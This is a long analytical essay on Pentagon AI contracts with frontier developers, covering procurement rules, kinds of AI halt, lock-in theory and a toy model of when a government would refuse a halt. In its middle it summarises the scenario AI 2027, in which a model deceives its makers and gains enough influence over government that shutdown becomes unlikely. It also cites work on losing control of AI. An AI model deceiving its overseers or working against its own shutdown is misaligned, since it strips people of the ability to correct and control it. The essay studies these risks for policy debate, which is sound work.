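# Pentagon contracts with frontier AI developers as a sign that halting AI is getting harder

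## How the Pentagon buys AI, and what halting AI could mean

The US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, now buys AI from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. By July 2025 it had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (which some reports call SpaceX or SpaceXAI), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). By May 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had agreed to run AI from eight technology companies on its classified networks.

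Some people who think more capable AI could do catastrophic harm, and want governments to keep the option of halting it, see these deals as a warning. They expect a government whose armed forces depend on a handful of companies to protect those companies from any stop order. Others see the deals as ordinary government purchasing that is small next to the companies' other revenue and easy to move between suppliers. Judging between these views takes some knowledge of how the Pentagon spends money and a more precise definition of "halting AI", a phrase people use for several different events.

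### From a budget request to money spent

Many of the Pentagon budget figures in the news are requests. Each year the president sends Congress a proposal for the coming fiscal year, which begins in October, and Congress can accept it, cut it, add to it or ignore parts of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) on appropriations explains that, under the Constitution, money leaves the Treasury only through an appropriation made by law. The Pentagon therefore can't spend the money in a request until Congress appropriates it.

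Congress then passes two kinds of law. The National Defense Authorization Act sets defense policy, imposes restrictions and authorizes programs, but it does not provide budget authority, the legal power to commit federal money. Budget authority comes from the appropriations act. Still, the authorization act has been a fairly reliable guide to what Congress goes on to fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) on the act.

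Once Congress has appropriated money, the Pentagon can obligate it, which means signing a contract or order that legally commits the government to pay. The government pays later, as the contractor delivers. Obligations are the first figures that reflect a binding commitment to a company, though officials can still end a contract early and recover unspent money.

Some defense money now comes through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending changes by simple majority, without the threat of a filibuster. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, Republicans used it in the fiscal 2026 cycle to approve roughly $150 billion in extra defense funding, and the administration then relied on it for $350 billion of its fiscal 2027 request, including $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. The Pentagon has argued that reconciliation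 suits large, one-time investments. House appropriators called the plan "risky and uncoordinated" and wanted recurring needs funded in the yearly bill. One-time money for AI is weaker evidence of a lasting commitment than funding that Congress renews every year.

Funding figures for a single program can differ widely. For Golden Dome, a planned missile-defense system, the administration requested $17.12 billion through reconciliation and $400 million through ordinary appropriations. The Senate Appropriations Committee included $9.4 billion in a bill that had not yet become law. That was more than twenty times the ordinary request but about $8.1 billion less than the combined request.

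The government may spend up to a contract's ceiling but is not required to spend that much. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, describes a ten-year Army agreement, with a ceiling of $21.9 billion, for Microsoft to adapt its augmented-reality headset for soldiers. The headset had hardware and software problems, and the Army cut back both the program and the value of the award. By April 2025 the Army had obligated about $1.4 billion, roughly 6 percent of the original ceiling.

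### The prototype agreement

The headset deal used an unusual kind of contract called an "other transaction agreement," and the Pentagon chose a closely related kind for OpenAI's $200 million award in 2025. Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long rulebook on how agencies must advertise, compete, price and audit their contracts. Other transaction agreements are not covered by it. Congress first gave DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the power to make such agreements in 1989, then made the power permanent, extended it to the whole department and widened it from research to prototypes and production.

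Officials and a company negotiate the terms from what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper." According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on these agreements, they are exempt from most of the statutory rules on solicitation, publication, competition and pricing. Ethics and national security rules still apply. A company can pitch with a short white paper or a presentation instead of a formal bid. The agreements appeal to the Pentagon because they are fast and give it access to firms that would rather not set up government-style accounting to win a modest contract.

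To use the agreement for a prototype, the Pentagon must meet one of four conditions. The most familiar is that at least one "nontraditional" defense contractor or nonprofit research institution takes part. Large companies can qualify as nontraditional, and GAO counts Microsoft as one that does.

The stage after the prototype matters more for dependence. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*, officials may award production work without further competition if the Pentagon chose the prototype competitively, the company completed it successfully and the original agreement provided for follow-on production. A rival that loses out this way has fewer places to challenge the award than under an ordinary contract, because the Government Accountability Office generally cannot hear protests about these agreements and the division of other cases among the courts is unclear.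 According to the Congressional Research Service, as of December 2024, prototype projects above $500 million and follow-on production above $100 million required notice to Congress and a written finding by Pentagon leaders that the work was essential to critical national security objectives.

So a small prototype award can be worth much more than its face value to the company that holds it, though it is hard to say how often. Pentagon obligations under these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024, but the department does not know how many of its prototypes led to production. GAO checked 48 awards that the Pentagon had reported as standard production contracts growing out of prototypes and found that only seven were. Among 18 weapon programs that began with prototype agreements, GAO found that only two planned to move into production without a new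 competition. Ten had switched or planned to switch to standard contracts, partly because officials wanted to see costs more clearly.

Those 18 programs were mostly missiles, satellites and vehicles, and the auditors warn against generalizing from them. Purchases of software, including AI models, may go differently. Space Force officials told the auditors that the noncompetitive route suited one of their projects because it was small and software-heavy. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made other transactions the default for programs on the Pentagon's software acquisition path.

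### The network levels

Where a model runs affects how hard it is to replace. The Pentagon sorts cloud systems by the sensitivity of the information they hold, using numbered "impact levels" that skip some numbers. According to the *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* from DISA, the agency that runs much of the Pentagon's networking, Level 2 covers information approved for public release, Level 4 covers sensitive but unclassified information, Level 5 adds unclassified national security systems, and Level 6 covers classified information up to secret. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes Level 7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

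The Pentagon also runs GenAI.mil, a secure platform for unclassified work, so "the military uses this model" can mean anything from drafting memos to analyzing intelligence. DISA approves individual cloud services rather than companies, so a company with one approved product still needs approval for the next, which adds time to any replacement.

### Three kinds of halt

Removing a supplier ends the use of one company's models but leaves rivals' models available. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Anthropic had insisted on contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon held that it must be free to use software for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI, xAI and others supplied replacements.

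A deployment halt switches off models already in use, whether from one developer or from all of them. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both for every customer. Some "trusted" American organizations regained access to Mythos 5 two weeks later, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, and the department lifted all the restrictions on June 30.

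A development halt stops the training of more capable models and leaves existing ones running. The best-known proposal is a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk. The signatories asked every AI lab to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. No leading developer paused.

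Military reliance makes each of these harder to a different degree. Removing a supplier is harder the more the Pentagon relies on that one company. If the Pentagon used AI for everything but could switch suppliers in a week, it would have little reason to resist. In 2026 it could not switch that fast, and Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees its technology programs, admitted this. He said it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

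The Pentagon's reliance on AI would make a deployment halt most difficult if it covered every developer. The military would have no substitute to switch to, and units that had rebuilt their work around these tools would be disrupted from the first day.

The Pentagon's use of AI has less bearing on a halt to development. Models already on its networks would keep working, so officers who use them every day would notice nothing at first. The Pentagon would lose the improvements it expected, and its leaders might fear that China would keep training new models. Those are real reasons to object, but a government could have them without having bought any AI models. Heavy daily use is therefore strong evidence that switching AI off would be hard, but weaker evidence that it would be hard to pause development, as the 2023 letter asked.

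### Lock-in, and what would count as a sign of it

The underlying worry is lock-in, a state in which past adoption has made stopping so expensive or disruptive that decision-makers refuse to do it even when they see good reason to. This definition excludes officials who keep a system because it works well and those who stop despite the expense or disruption.

One factor is switching cost, the money, time and lost capability involved in replacing a supplier. Nobody outside the government has a good figure for AI models. The Congressional Research Service lists the difficulty and cost of changing models among the questions Congress might ask. High switching costs can lock the Pentagon into a single company, which it says it wants to avoid. In *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the announcement of the eight-company deal, the War Department promised an architecture that "prevents AI vendor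 lock". But having many suppliers does not reduce reliance on AI itself, and could increase it by making AI safer to depend on.

A government may also protect a company for reasons that have little to do with switching. It may treat the company's success as a national interest, which makes the company a "national champion". The same announcement calls American leadership in AI "indispensable to national security", which is a premise for such a policy. But it links that leadership to a thriving field of developers, not to any one of them, so the champion, if there is one, may be the industry as a whole.

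None of these conditions is directly visible, so outsiders have to rely on indicators they can observe and count. A useful indicator changes before the government blocks a halt, early enough to give warning, and does not change for unrelated reasons. Army obligations under the prototype agreements, for example, peaked in fiscal 2021, but $3.4 billion of that year's total went to developing a COVID-19 vaccine, so the peak is not a reliable sign of growing dependence on technology companies.

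### From Project Maven to the end of 2024

The Pentagon's dealings with commercial AI companies began in earnest with Project Maven, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work set up in April 2017. Its first task was to use machine learning to identify people, vehicles and buildings in drone footage, because the military was collecting far more video than its analysts could watch. Google was one of the contractors. When Google's role became widely known inside the company in early 2018, several thousand employees signed a letter asking its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and some resigned.

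In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the Maven contract when it expired the following year. It also published AI principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Other contractors took over the work, including the data-analysis company Palantir, whose Maven software later became one of the main ways frontier models reached military users. In this first dispute, Google left by choice, and the Pentagon continued the project without forcing it to stay. But the technology was new, and few military units depended on it yet.

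For some years afterwards, the new language-model companies avoided military work. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed those words but kept a ban on using its tools to develop weapons or harm people. In June, Anthropic added exceptions to its usage policy that let selected government agencies use its Claude models for tasks such as analyzing foreign intelligence. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic also claimed that month to be the first company to deploy frontier models on classified government networks.

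In November 2024 Meta allowed American defense and national security agencies and their contractors to use its Llama models, whose license had barred military use. Within days Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that they would offer Claude to intelligence and defense agencies through Palantir's Level 6 environment. In December OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, a maker of drones and other weapons, on systems that detect and shoot down hostile drones.

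## The case that military reliance makes a halt harder to order

By the end of 2024 several leading American developers had allowed the armed forces to use their models, though few units yet depended on them. People who want to keep the option of a halt worry that officers will rebuild their work around the models and let older methods lapse. Contractors and officials would then have reasons to defend the arrangement, much of which would be secret, and a presidential order to stop AI would look like disarming in front of China.

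Scholars of earlier technologies worked out most of the steps in this argument. Some writers on AI risk have applied them to frontier models, but they usually discuss the military in only a sentence or a paragraph, and several leave readers to infer the last step, the refusal to halt.

### Why controlling a technology late is expensive

The sociologist David Collingridge described the basic problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, a government could change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. Later the harm is plain, but by then industries and habits have grown up around the technology. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him as saying that once people see the need for change, "change has become expensive, difficult and time-consuming." In 1908, to use one of his examples, it would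 have been easy to alter how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution.

Controlling a technology late is hard partly for political reasons. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, argues that by the time regulators know what they want to control, they face "constituencies that have accreted around the technology" and have an interest in keeping it.

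Collingridge called late control of a technology "costly and slow," but a government can accept a high cost if it wants to. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*, which quotes that passage, denies that he found a true dilemma. To conclude that officials would refuse a halt because of its cost, one must also explain why the cost keeps growing and why they won't accept it.

### From daily use to dependence

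The economist W. Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modeled people choosing between technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. An early accident can put one technology ahead, and its lead then draws in more users. The economy can end up locked into a technology that isn't the most efficient, and standard taxes and subsidies may not undo the lock-in.

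The political scientist Paul Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, explains the pattern with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, adds another of the same color and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the second rises from one half to two thirds, and after two reds it is three quarters. The final mix could be anywhere from nearly all red to nearly all black, but the early draws largely decide it. A draw made when the urn already holds thousands of balls hardly matters.

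Arthur identified four conditions that make a technology behave like this, and all of them could apply when a military unit adopts a model:

- Set-up costs are high. Someone has to get the model approved for a classified network and connect it to the unit's data, and nobody wants to do that twice.
- Users learn. Analysts find out which requests work and where the model tends to go wrong, and some of that knowledge is useless with a different model.
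- Users gain from coordinating. Contractors offer the model inside their own systems, as Palantir did with Claude, and other offices come to expect its output.
- People act on what they expect others to choose. A contractor that thinks the Pentagon will keep a model builds for that model, which makes the Pentagon likelier to keep it.

Arthur's model describes competition between technologies, so it best explains how the Pentagon could get stuck with one company. The Pentagon could get stuck with AI itself only if AI is competing with the old way of doing the work, and the old way gets worse or disappears.

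The military could lose its ability to work without AI by neglecting human skills. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence to AI without a sudden takeover, describes "anticipatory disinvestment," in which firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, even before the machines can do the job. The paper applies this to the economy, but an army that expects models to translate intercepted messages has the same reason to train fewer linguists. A few years later, its linguists would have retired, and it could not replace them within a month if Washington ordered a halt.

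*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the idea to combat. It predicts that in an arms race, military leaders who compare people with AI systems will "inevitably conclude" that the systems should replace the people, and that operations will then become too complex for meaningful human oversight. The word "inevitably" leaves little room for the many ways a military bureaucracy can resist change.

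As a result, the government has the right to stop a system but no good way to do without it. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an organization can keep its legal authority over an AI system, and its physical access to it, while "it lacks a workable alternative". The paper lists three safeguards against this: independent fallback systems, staff who keep the old expertise, and tested transition procedures. An armed force that practices working without its models would avoid this outcome.

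### Who would defend the arrangement

Some people who might oppose a halt are already easy to identify. *Business of Military AI*, a study from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, quotes Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, warning that the West has "lost deterrence" against China because of excessive regulation and bureaucracy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has called the pace of buying new weapons technology "unacceptably slow". Both men were arguing for faster purchasing and were not discussing a halt. Still, an official who thinks slow purchasing endangers the country is unlikely to welcome an order to stop.

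The developers have their own reasons to resist a halt. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026), who works at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects them to lobby against restraint. He points out that the leaders of AI companies reached their positions partly because they believe in the benefits of advanced AI, and that they probably expect large personal rewards from building it.

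Pierson explains why such groups can prevail in government even when a different policy would be better in the long run. Officials with authority can use it to rewrite the rules in their own favor, so a small advantage grows. They also have short time horizons. Pierson cites David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, who declined to spend political capital on Social Security's long-term finances because they would be "some other guy's problem" in 2010. The drawbacks of switching policy are immediate, Pierson writes, while the benefits generally come later and go "to someone else". A president who halted military AI would take the blame for a weaker force this year. Any disaster the halt prevented might have come under a successor, and nobody could prove it would have happened.

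The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected to theories of this kind, arguing that markets seldom stay on a worse path when a better one is available, because investors who see the long-run gain will pay for the switch. Pierson grants that this argument has merit for private firms but thinks it has limited relevance to politics, where agencies rarely face a competitor that can take their customers and it is hard to measure how well a policy works. The Pentagon is a partial exception because it competes with foreign militaries, but that competition would put it at a disadvantage for lacking useful AI, not for using AI that endangers everyone.

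Pierson also notes that governments can sometimes force a whole society onto a new path at once, as Britain did with the metric system. He considers this a modest case because switching cost little and the main difficulty was getting everyone to move together. He doubts that governments will generally be willing to do the same when switching is costly.

Secrecy also limits who can dispute the military's need for a model. When the military uses a model on classified networks, the officials who know how much it matters are largely those who bought it or use it every day. Most outsiders cannot check a claim that switching it off would leave a dangerous gap, and members of Congress who can see the evidence cannot discuss it in public.

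*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) takes this argument furthest. In its detailed fictional scenario, the best models of a leading developer called OpenBrain are months ahead of anything the public knows about, and a small group of company leaders and government officials makes the crucial decisions with little oversight. When evidence emerges that the newest model has been deceiving its makers, the senior Defense Department officials who help decide whether to slow down "stand to lose a lot of power" if development slows.

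In *AI 2027*, the decision whether to race or slow down comes before heavy military use of AI. The government deploys OpenBrain's AI "aggressively throughout the military" only in the ending where the company races, partly because China is close behind. After that, the AI has enough influence over the government that a shutdown becomes very unlikely. Heavy military use therefore results from the first refusal to stop and causes only later ones. In the scenario's late 2026, before that decision, the Defense Department is already expanding its contracts with OpenBrain, but bureaucracy and procurement rules slow the integration.

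### How a halt comes to look like disarmament

Once soldiers depend on the models and a rival has its own, opponents of a halt can describe it as giving up a weapon. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which treats advanced AI as a matter of deterrence between great powers, argues that "unraveling AI from the military would endanger a nation's security" because a modern force without it would be outmatched. It describes this dependence as the result of a series of small decisions, each of which saved time or money and looked sensible at the time.

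This is the most direct statement of the argument among the works on frontier AI discussed here, but it is about automated defense systems, and mainly about the risk that people will cede control to them. A language model that drafts memos or sorts intelligence reports would have to become far more important before removing it meant losing a war.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also suggests why leaders might keep going even if they believed the danger was real. During the Cold War, some people said "Better dead than Red", meaning that losing to the Soviet Union would be worse than risking nuclear war. Officials in an AI race could reason the same way and accept a more than ten percent chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind. By comparison, when Manhattan Project scientists worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton set the acceptable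 risk at three in a million.

The other writers say less about the military. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a country that relies on people for its defense may fall behind one that hands more power to AI, so limits on AI need international coordination to work. This explains why a government would adopt AI, but readers must infer that it would then resist a halt. Barnett says explicitly that dependence makes restraint harder, but he mentions the military only as one item in a list. As AI becomes part of "the economy, military, and daily life", he writes, the most visible downsides of restraint will grow. He considers this dependence difficult to reverse, but thinks other developments, such as the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, would be almost impossible to reverse.

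### When would a government refuse?

A simple inequality helps to keep these pressures apart. It is an illustration, and all the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a government opposes a halt when

S + R > G

Here S is the military capability lost to the halt, calculated as the monthly loss multiplied by the number of months until the armed forces get the capability back. R is the position the country would lose if its rivals carried on. G is the danger the government believes the halt would avoid. All three are measured in the same arbitrary points. All three are beliefs, so it matters that the offices using the models would supply much of the estimate of S.

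S is the monthly loss multiplied by the recovery time, so heavier use and lapsed skills compound each other. Suppose that in its first year with a model, the military would lose 2 points a month for 3 months if it had to stop, making S 6. Three years later it would lose 10 points a month, and recovery would take 12 months because the old methods would be gone, making S 120. The monthly loss is then five times higher and the recovery time four times longer, so S is twenty times higher. Collingridge's dilemma also fits these terms. In the first year S is tiny, but so is G, since nobody has seen any harm yet, and by the time G has reached 100, S is 120.

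The table applies the inequality to each kind of halt.

| Halt | Lost per month | Months to restore | S | R | S + R | G | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one company, no replacement ready | 10 | 6 | 60 | 5 | 65 | 20 | opposes |
| Remove one company, replacements ready | 10 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 20 | accepts |
| Switch off every developer's models | 10 | 12 | 120 | 40 | 160 | 100 | opposes |
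| Pause training, current models are enough | 0 | 12 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 100 | accepts |
| Pause training, plans rely on the next model | 6 | 12 | 72 | 40 | 112 | 100 | opposes |

In the first two rows, R is small because other American developers carry on, and G is small because only one company's models are removed. Having replacements ready cuts the recovery time from six months to one, which is enough to change the government's answer. A government that ordered such a removal before replacements were ready, as President Trump did with Anthropic in February 2026, would have to assign a lower S or a higher G than in the first row. For the Pentagon, a deployment halt that covered only one developer would be much like the cases in these rows.

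In the third row, recovery takes twelve months however many suppliers there are. If having more suppliers led officers to use AI more heavily, and the monthly loss rose from 10 points to 15, S would rise from 120 to 180. So a Pentagon that avoids dependence on any one company may find it easier to drop a single supplier but harder to accept a general shutdown.

A pause in training leaves S at zero in the fourth row, because the models on military networks keep running. The government's decision then depends only on R and G, and it would have to fear its rivals much more than in this example to refuse the pause.

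The only difference in the last row is that the military has planned around a model that does not exist yet. For example, the designers of a drone program might assume that next year's model will be able to coordinate a swarm. A pause would deprive them of a capability they were counting on, so S rises from 0 to 72.

There is some evidence that the Pentagon thinks this way. In *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Dahlgren (2024) observed that the Pentagon's AI strategies "hinge on continued commercial innovation in AI". He raised the possibility that training a model is a form of defense production, in which case officials should ask how regulation would affect the military's suppliers. He was writing about limits on releasing open models, which anyone can download, and did not discuss a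 pause. But an official who saw training as defense production could object that a pause would interrupt it, even if every model in service kept working.

The opposition a halt would face therefore depends on its details. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, defines a "Halt" as a global moratorium on the development and deployment of frontier systems. If this moratorium covered models already in military use, it would face the opposition described in the third row. Barnett would ideally let existing models keep running, partly because this makes a halt politically easier, which puts his plan in the fourth or fifth row.

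That exemption may not last. Barnett's plan allows existing models to run on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous. Once a developer has trained one that is, governments would also have to monitor or restrict the running of models. That is much harder than controlling training, because a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. These controls would also bring a training pause closer to the third row, and inspectors would want to check the military's own systems too.

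The government's decision also depends on what rivals do. If China stopped training as well, R would fall to zero. In the last row, S + R would then drop from 112 to 72, which is below G, so the government would accept the pause. In the third row, the total would drop only to 120, and the government would still refuse.

However, military use makes such an agreement harder to reach. Barnett notes that states may hold large numbers of AI chips in sensitive military data centers and may refuse to let anyone track them. A rival that cannot inspect those sites cannot know whether training has stopped. He sees some precedent for solving this problem in the START treaties, in which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust. But he thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept similar inspections of AI sites today.

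## Three reasons to doubt that contracts show lock-in

Skeptics give three different reasons to doubt that Pentagon contracts make AI harder to halt. Defense officials say they can change suppliers, so they don't depend on any one company. Some strategists think a government that fears China would refuse a halt even if its military had never bought an AI model. A few writers expect close ties to make a halt easier, because a government can more readily stop companies it already supervises.

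### Small agreements and several suppliers

The Pentagon's formal commitments are light. The four contracts it signed in July 2025 had modest spending ceilings and the same broad task, which *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) described as developing AI workflows for national security missions. The government can generally end a federal contract "for convenience", even if the company has done nothing wrong, and a prototype award expires if there is no follow-on contract.

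Pentagon policy also favors suppliers that can be replaced. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy called for systems that "must enable component replacement at commercial velocity". Engineers could then replace a model without rebuilding everything around it. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave agencies 120 days to update their purchasing so that they could quickly bring in models from several vendors. It also directed them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave the reason when he told CNBC that "overreliance on one vendor is never a good thing", a remark quoted in Business Today's *US military expands Google AI partnership for classified work*.

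Replacement also seems to be getting faster. Newer AI companies say the military now brings them onto secret and top-secret networks in under three months, down from eighteen months or longer, according to The Indian Express' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*. If network approval were the only delay, cutting it from eighteen months to three would shrink S, the capability lost in a halt, by five sixths. In practice, analysts also have to rebuild their tools and learn what errors the new model makes.

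Official figures suggest that most use is still light. The War Department reported in May 2026 that 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil and had entered "tens of millions" of prompts in five months, or roughly 3 to 15 prompts per person per month. Stanley told CNBC that AI was saving "literally thousands of man-hours" a week. Eight thousand hours a week, for example, would be the work of 200 full-time employees in one of the largest employers in the world. But the averages don't show how much the heaviest users rely on AI, and the GenAI.mil figures exclude classified work, where AI may be hardest to do without.

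But the small size of these contracts is weak evidence that the Pentagon could easily do without the services. A military base spends little on water, for example, but could not operate without it.

In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) attribute the military's dependence to ownership and data. They write that the military mostly rents its AI, so it has limited control over the models and the data that feed them. One of their examples is the Maven Smart System, the platform that grew out of Project Maven and now supports many targeting operations. Taxpayers paid for its development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. The platform holds data from sensors, commercial brokers and the open web, and the tools that process this data include language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. If the Pentagon canceled its contract for one of these models,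 it would still need Palantir to connect the next one.

The dependence here is mainly on Palantir, whose platform would keep running if a halt were aimed at OpenAI or Google. But the platform would be less useful without a good language model, so Palantir has a reason to object to a halt.

The number of suppliers can also be misleading. The Pentagon had agreements with four developers from July 2025, but Vincent reported that Emil Michael has since admitted it came to rely on a single model. The eight companies now cleared for classified networks do different jobs. Federal News Network's commentary *The Pentagon is rewriting how it buys AI* (2026) predicts that the Pentagon will get computing hardware from Nvidia, large-scale deployment from Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon Web Services, and connectivity from SpaceX. It names only OpenAI and Google as sources of frontier models, although xAI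 could be a third. Reflection helps supply open-weight models, which the Pentagon could inspect and run itself. If the frontier developers all had to stop at once, Nvidia could not replace them.

The June memorandum allows for some companies being hard to drop. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to one year where a relationship is "necessary to responsibly steward United States national security", and they must report each one to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. A prudent government would include such a clause even if it never expected to use it. But if agencies kept granting new waivers for the same company, the right to cancel would have little effect.

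The January strategy also requires vendors to be able to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release and makes this "a primary procurement criterion", as quoted by Forecast International. The Pentagon must also report monthly on how fast its leading AI projects deploy, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). These rules make it easier to drop a company that falls behind. But they also point toward a different kind of dependence, because they accustom military planners to a steady supply of better models, which a pause in training would cut off.

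### Rivalry with China as the common cause

Some strategists would say that the main obstacle to a halt is competition with China. A government will refuse a halt even when S is zero if R, the ground its country would lose to rivals that carried on, is large enough.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply this reasoning to a voluntary moratorium, in which the great powers would all stop once AI showed certain hazardous abilities, such as hacking. They consider this implausible because "militaries desire precisely these hazardous capabilities". They add that without verification each power would suspect the others of secret work and continue its own. Their argument is about abilities that militaries want but do not have yet, so it does not depend on contracts or on militaries already relying on AI.

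Fear of falling behind rivals could lead officials both to buy more AI and to resist a pause. The White House's June memorandum cites rivals' progress as one reason to adopt AI faster, with the complaint that bureaucracy slowed the military while "our competitors continued to develop and deploy" their own systems. If the fear does both, it is a confounder, and purchases and resistance would rise together even if neither affected the other.

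Heavy military use of a technology can be correlated with refusals to halt it without causing them, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that on 100 occasions, in different countries and years, someone proposes to halt a military technology. On 50 of them the government fears a rival, and it refuses 80 percent of the time. On the other 50 it does not fear a rival, and it refuses 20 percent of the time. How heavily the armed forces use the technology does not affect the decision, but governments that fear a rival are more likely to be heavy users, so heavy users refuse more often.

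| | Heavy military use | Light military use |
|---|---|---|
| Government fears a rival | 32 refusals in 40 cases (80%) | 8 refusals in 10 cases (80%) |
| Government does not | 2 refusals in 10 cases (20%) | 8 refusals in 40 cases (20%) |
| All cases | 34 refusals in 50 cases (68%) | 16 refusals in 50 cases (32%) |

Heavy use does not raise the chance of a refusal in any of the upper rows, although it appears to more than double that chance in the bottom row. Testing whether military reliance matters requires comparing cases in which governments felt equally threatened but relied on the technology to different degrees. Recent American history offers few such comparisons, because Washington's concern about China and its purchases of AI have grown over the same years.

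Contracts that began as a symptom of rivalry with China could still create lock-in. Fear of China might lead the Pentagon to buy AI, and units might then drop their older methods. If relations with Beijing improved, R would fall quickly, but S would stay high until people had relearned the old work. A pause that China joined would help distinguish the two explanations. We would expect Washington to accept it if rivalry alone explains the contracts, but parts of the government to object if they have come to rely on AI.

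The contracts could also increase American fear of China. Companies that sell AI to the military have a commercial reason to stress the Chinese threat. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that if the United States treats frontier AI only as an asset to deny to China, Beijing will see each tie between an American developer and the government as "evidence of containment". China would then pull its own developers closer to the state, and Washington would take that as proof of a race. In that case, the contracts would be partly a cause of the fear as well as a symptom of it.

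Some critics think the race itself is more asserted than shown. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a response to an influential 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, draws on securitization theory, which holds that an issue becomes a matter of national security partly because influential people succeed in presenting it as one, and that this then justifies measures that would otherwise be unacceptable. The critique also draws on Sears's 2023 study of why great powers fail to deal with threats to humanity's existence. It places Aschenbrenner's account among the most dangerous narratives in that study because it gives national security such high priority. It also argues that he doesn't adequately consider a pause and is too pessimistic about international cooperation.

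Evidence about China gives these critics some support. According to the Cairo Review, China's AI sector is mainly an industrial policy project aimed at economic growth, unlike an old-style strategic weapons complex. Its "AI Plus" policy promotes AI in factories, services and public administration. But the Federal News Network commentary lists DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent among the companies contributing to Chinese military work, including target recognition and war-gaming. Both accounts can be true, and neither shows whether China would keep training more powerful models if the United States stopped and offered a way to verify the halt.

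The critics' argument is stronger on what officials ought to believe than on what they will do. R is a belief, so an exaggerated threat blocks a pause as effectively as a real one if officials believe it. The argument still implies that diplomacy could lower R. The Cairo Review reports that a dialogue on governing frontier models was under discussion at the US-China summit in May 2026, which suggests that both governments saw some room to talk.

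### Close ties as a way to stop

One reason for doubt is that military contracts could help a government halt AI. A government that inspects models before release may notice danger earlier. If it guards the developers' computers, a rival is less likely to steal a model and continue the work during a pause. As an important customer, it can also threaten to switch suppliers.

Aschenbrenner makes the best-known case for government control in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*. He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the United States will have some form of government project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The developers might stay private and work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He argues that no startup can withstand all-out Chinese espionage, and that no chief executive should have sole command of what would be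 the most powerful military weapon.

Aschenbrenner says much less about halting. He worries that competition could push the companies to race through the most dangerous period, and notes that they may want to "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems, which would require them to coordinate. He also imagines officials with ambiguous safety measurements who must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He leaves their decision open and admits that he isn't confident a government project would handle it competently. His case for government control therefore allows for delays of months within a project meant to win a race, but gives little support to the idea that such a government would accept a long halt.

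*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also argues for deeper government involvement on security grounds, claiming that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier developer. If true, that would also affect a halt, because a country that paused while its rival held copies of its best models would give up much of its lead.

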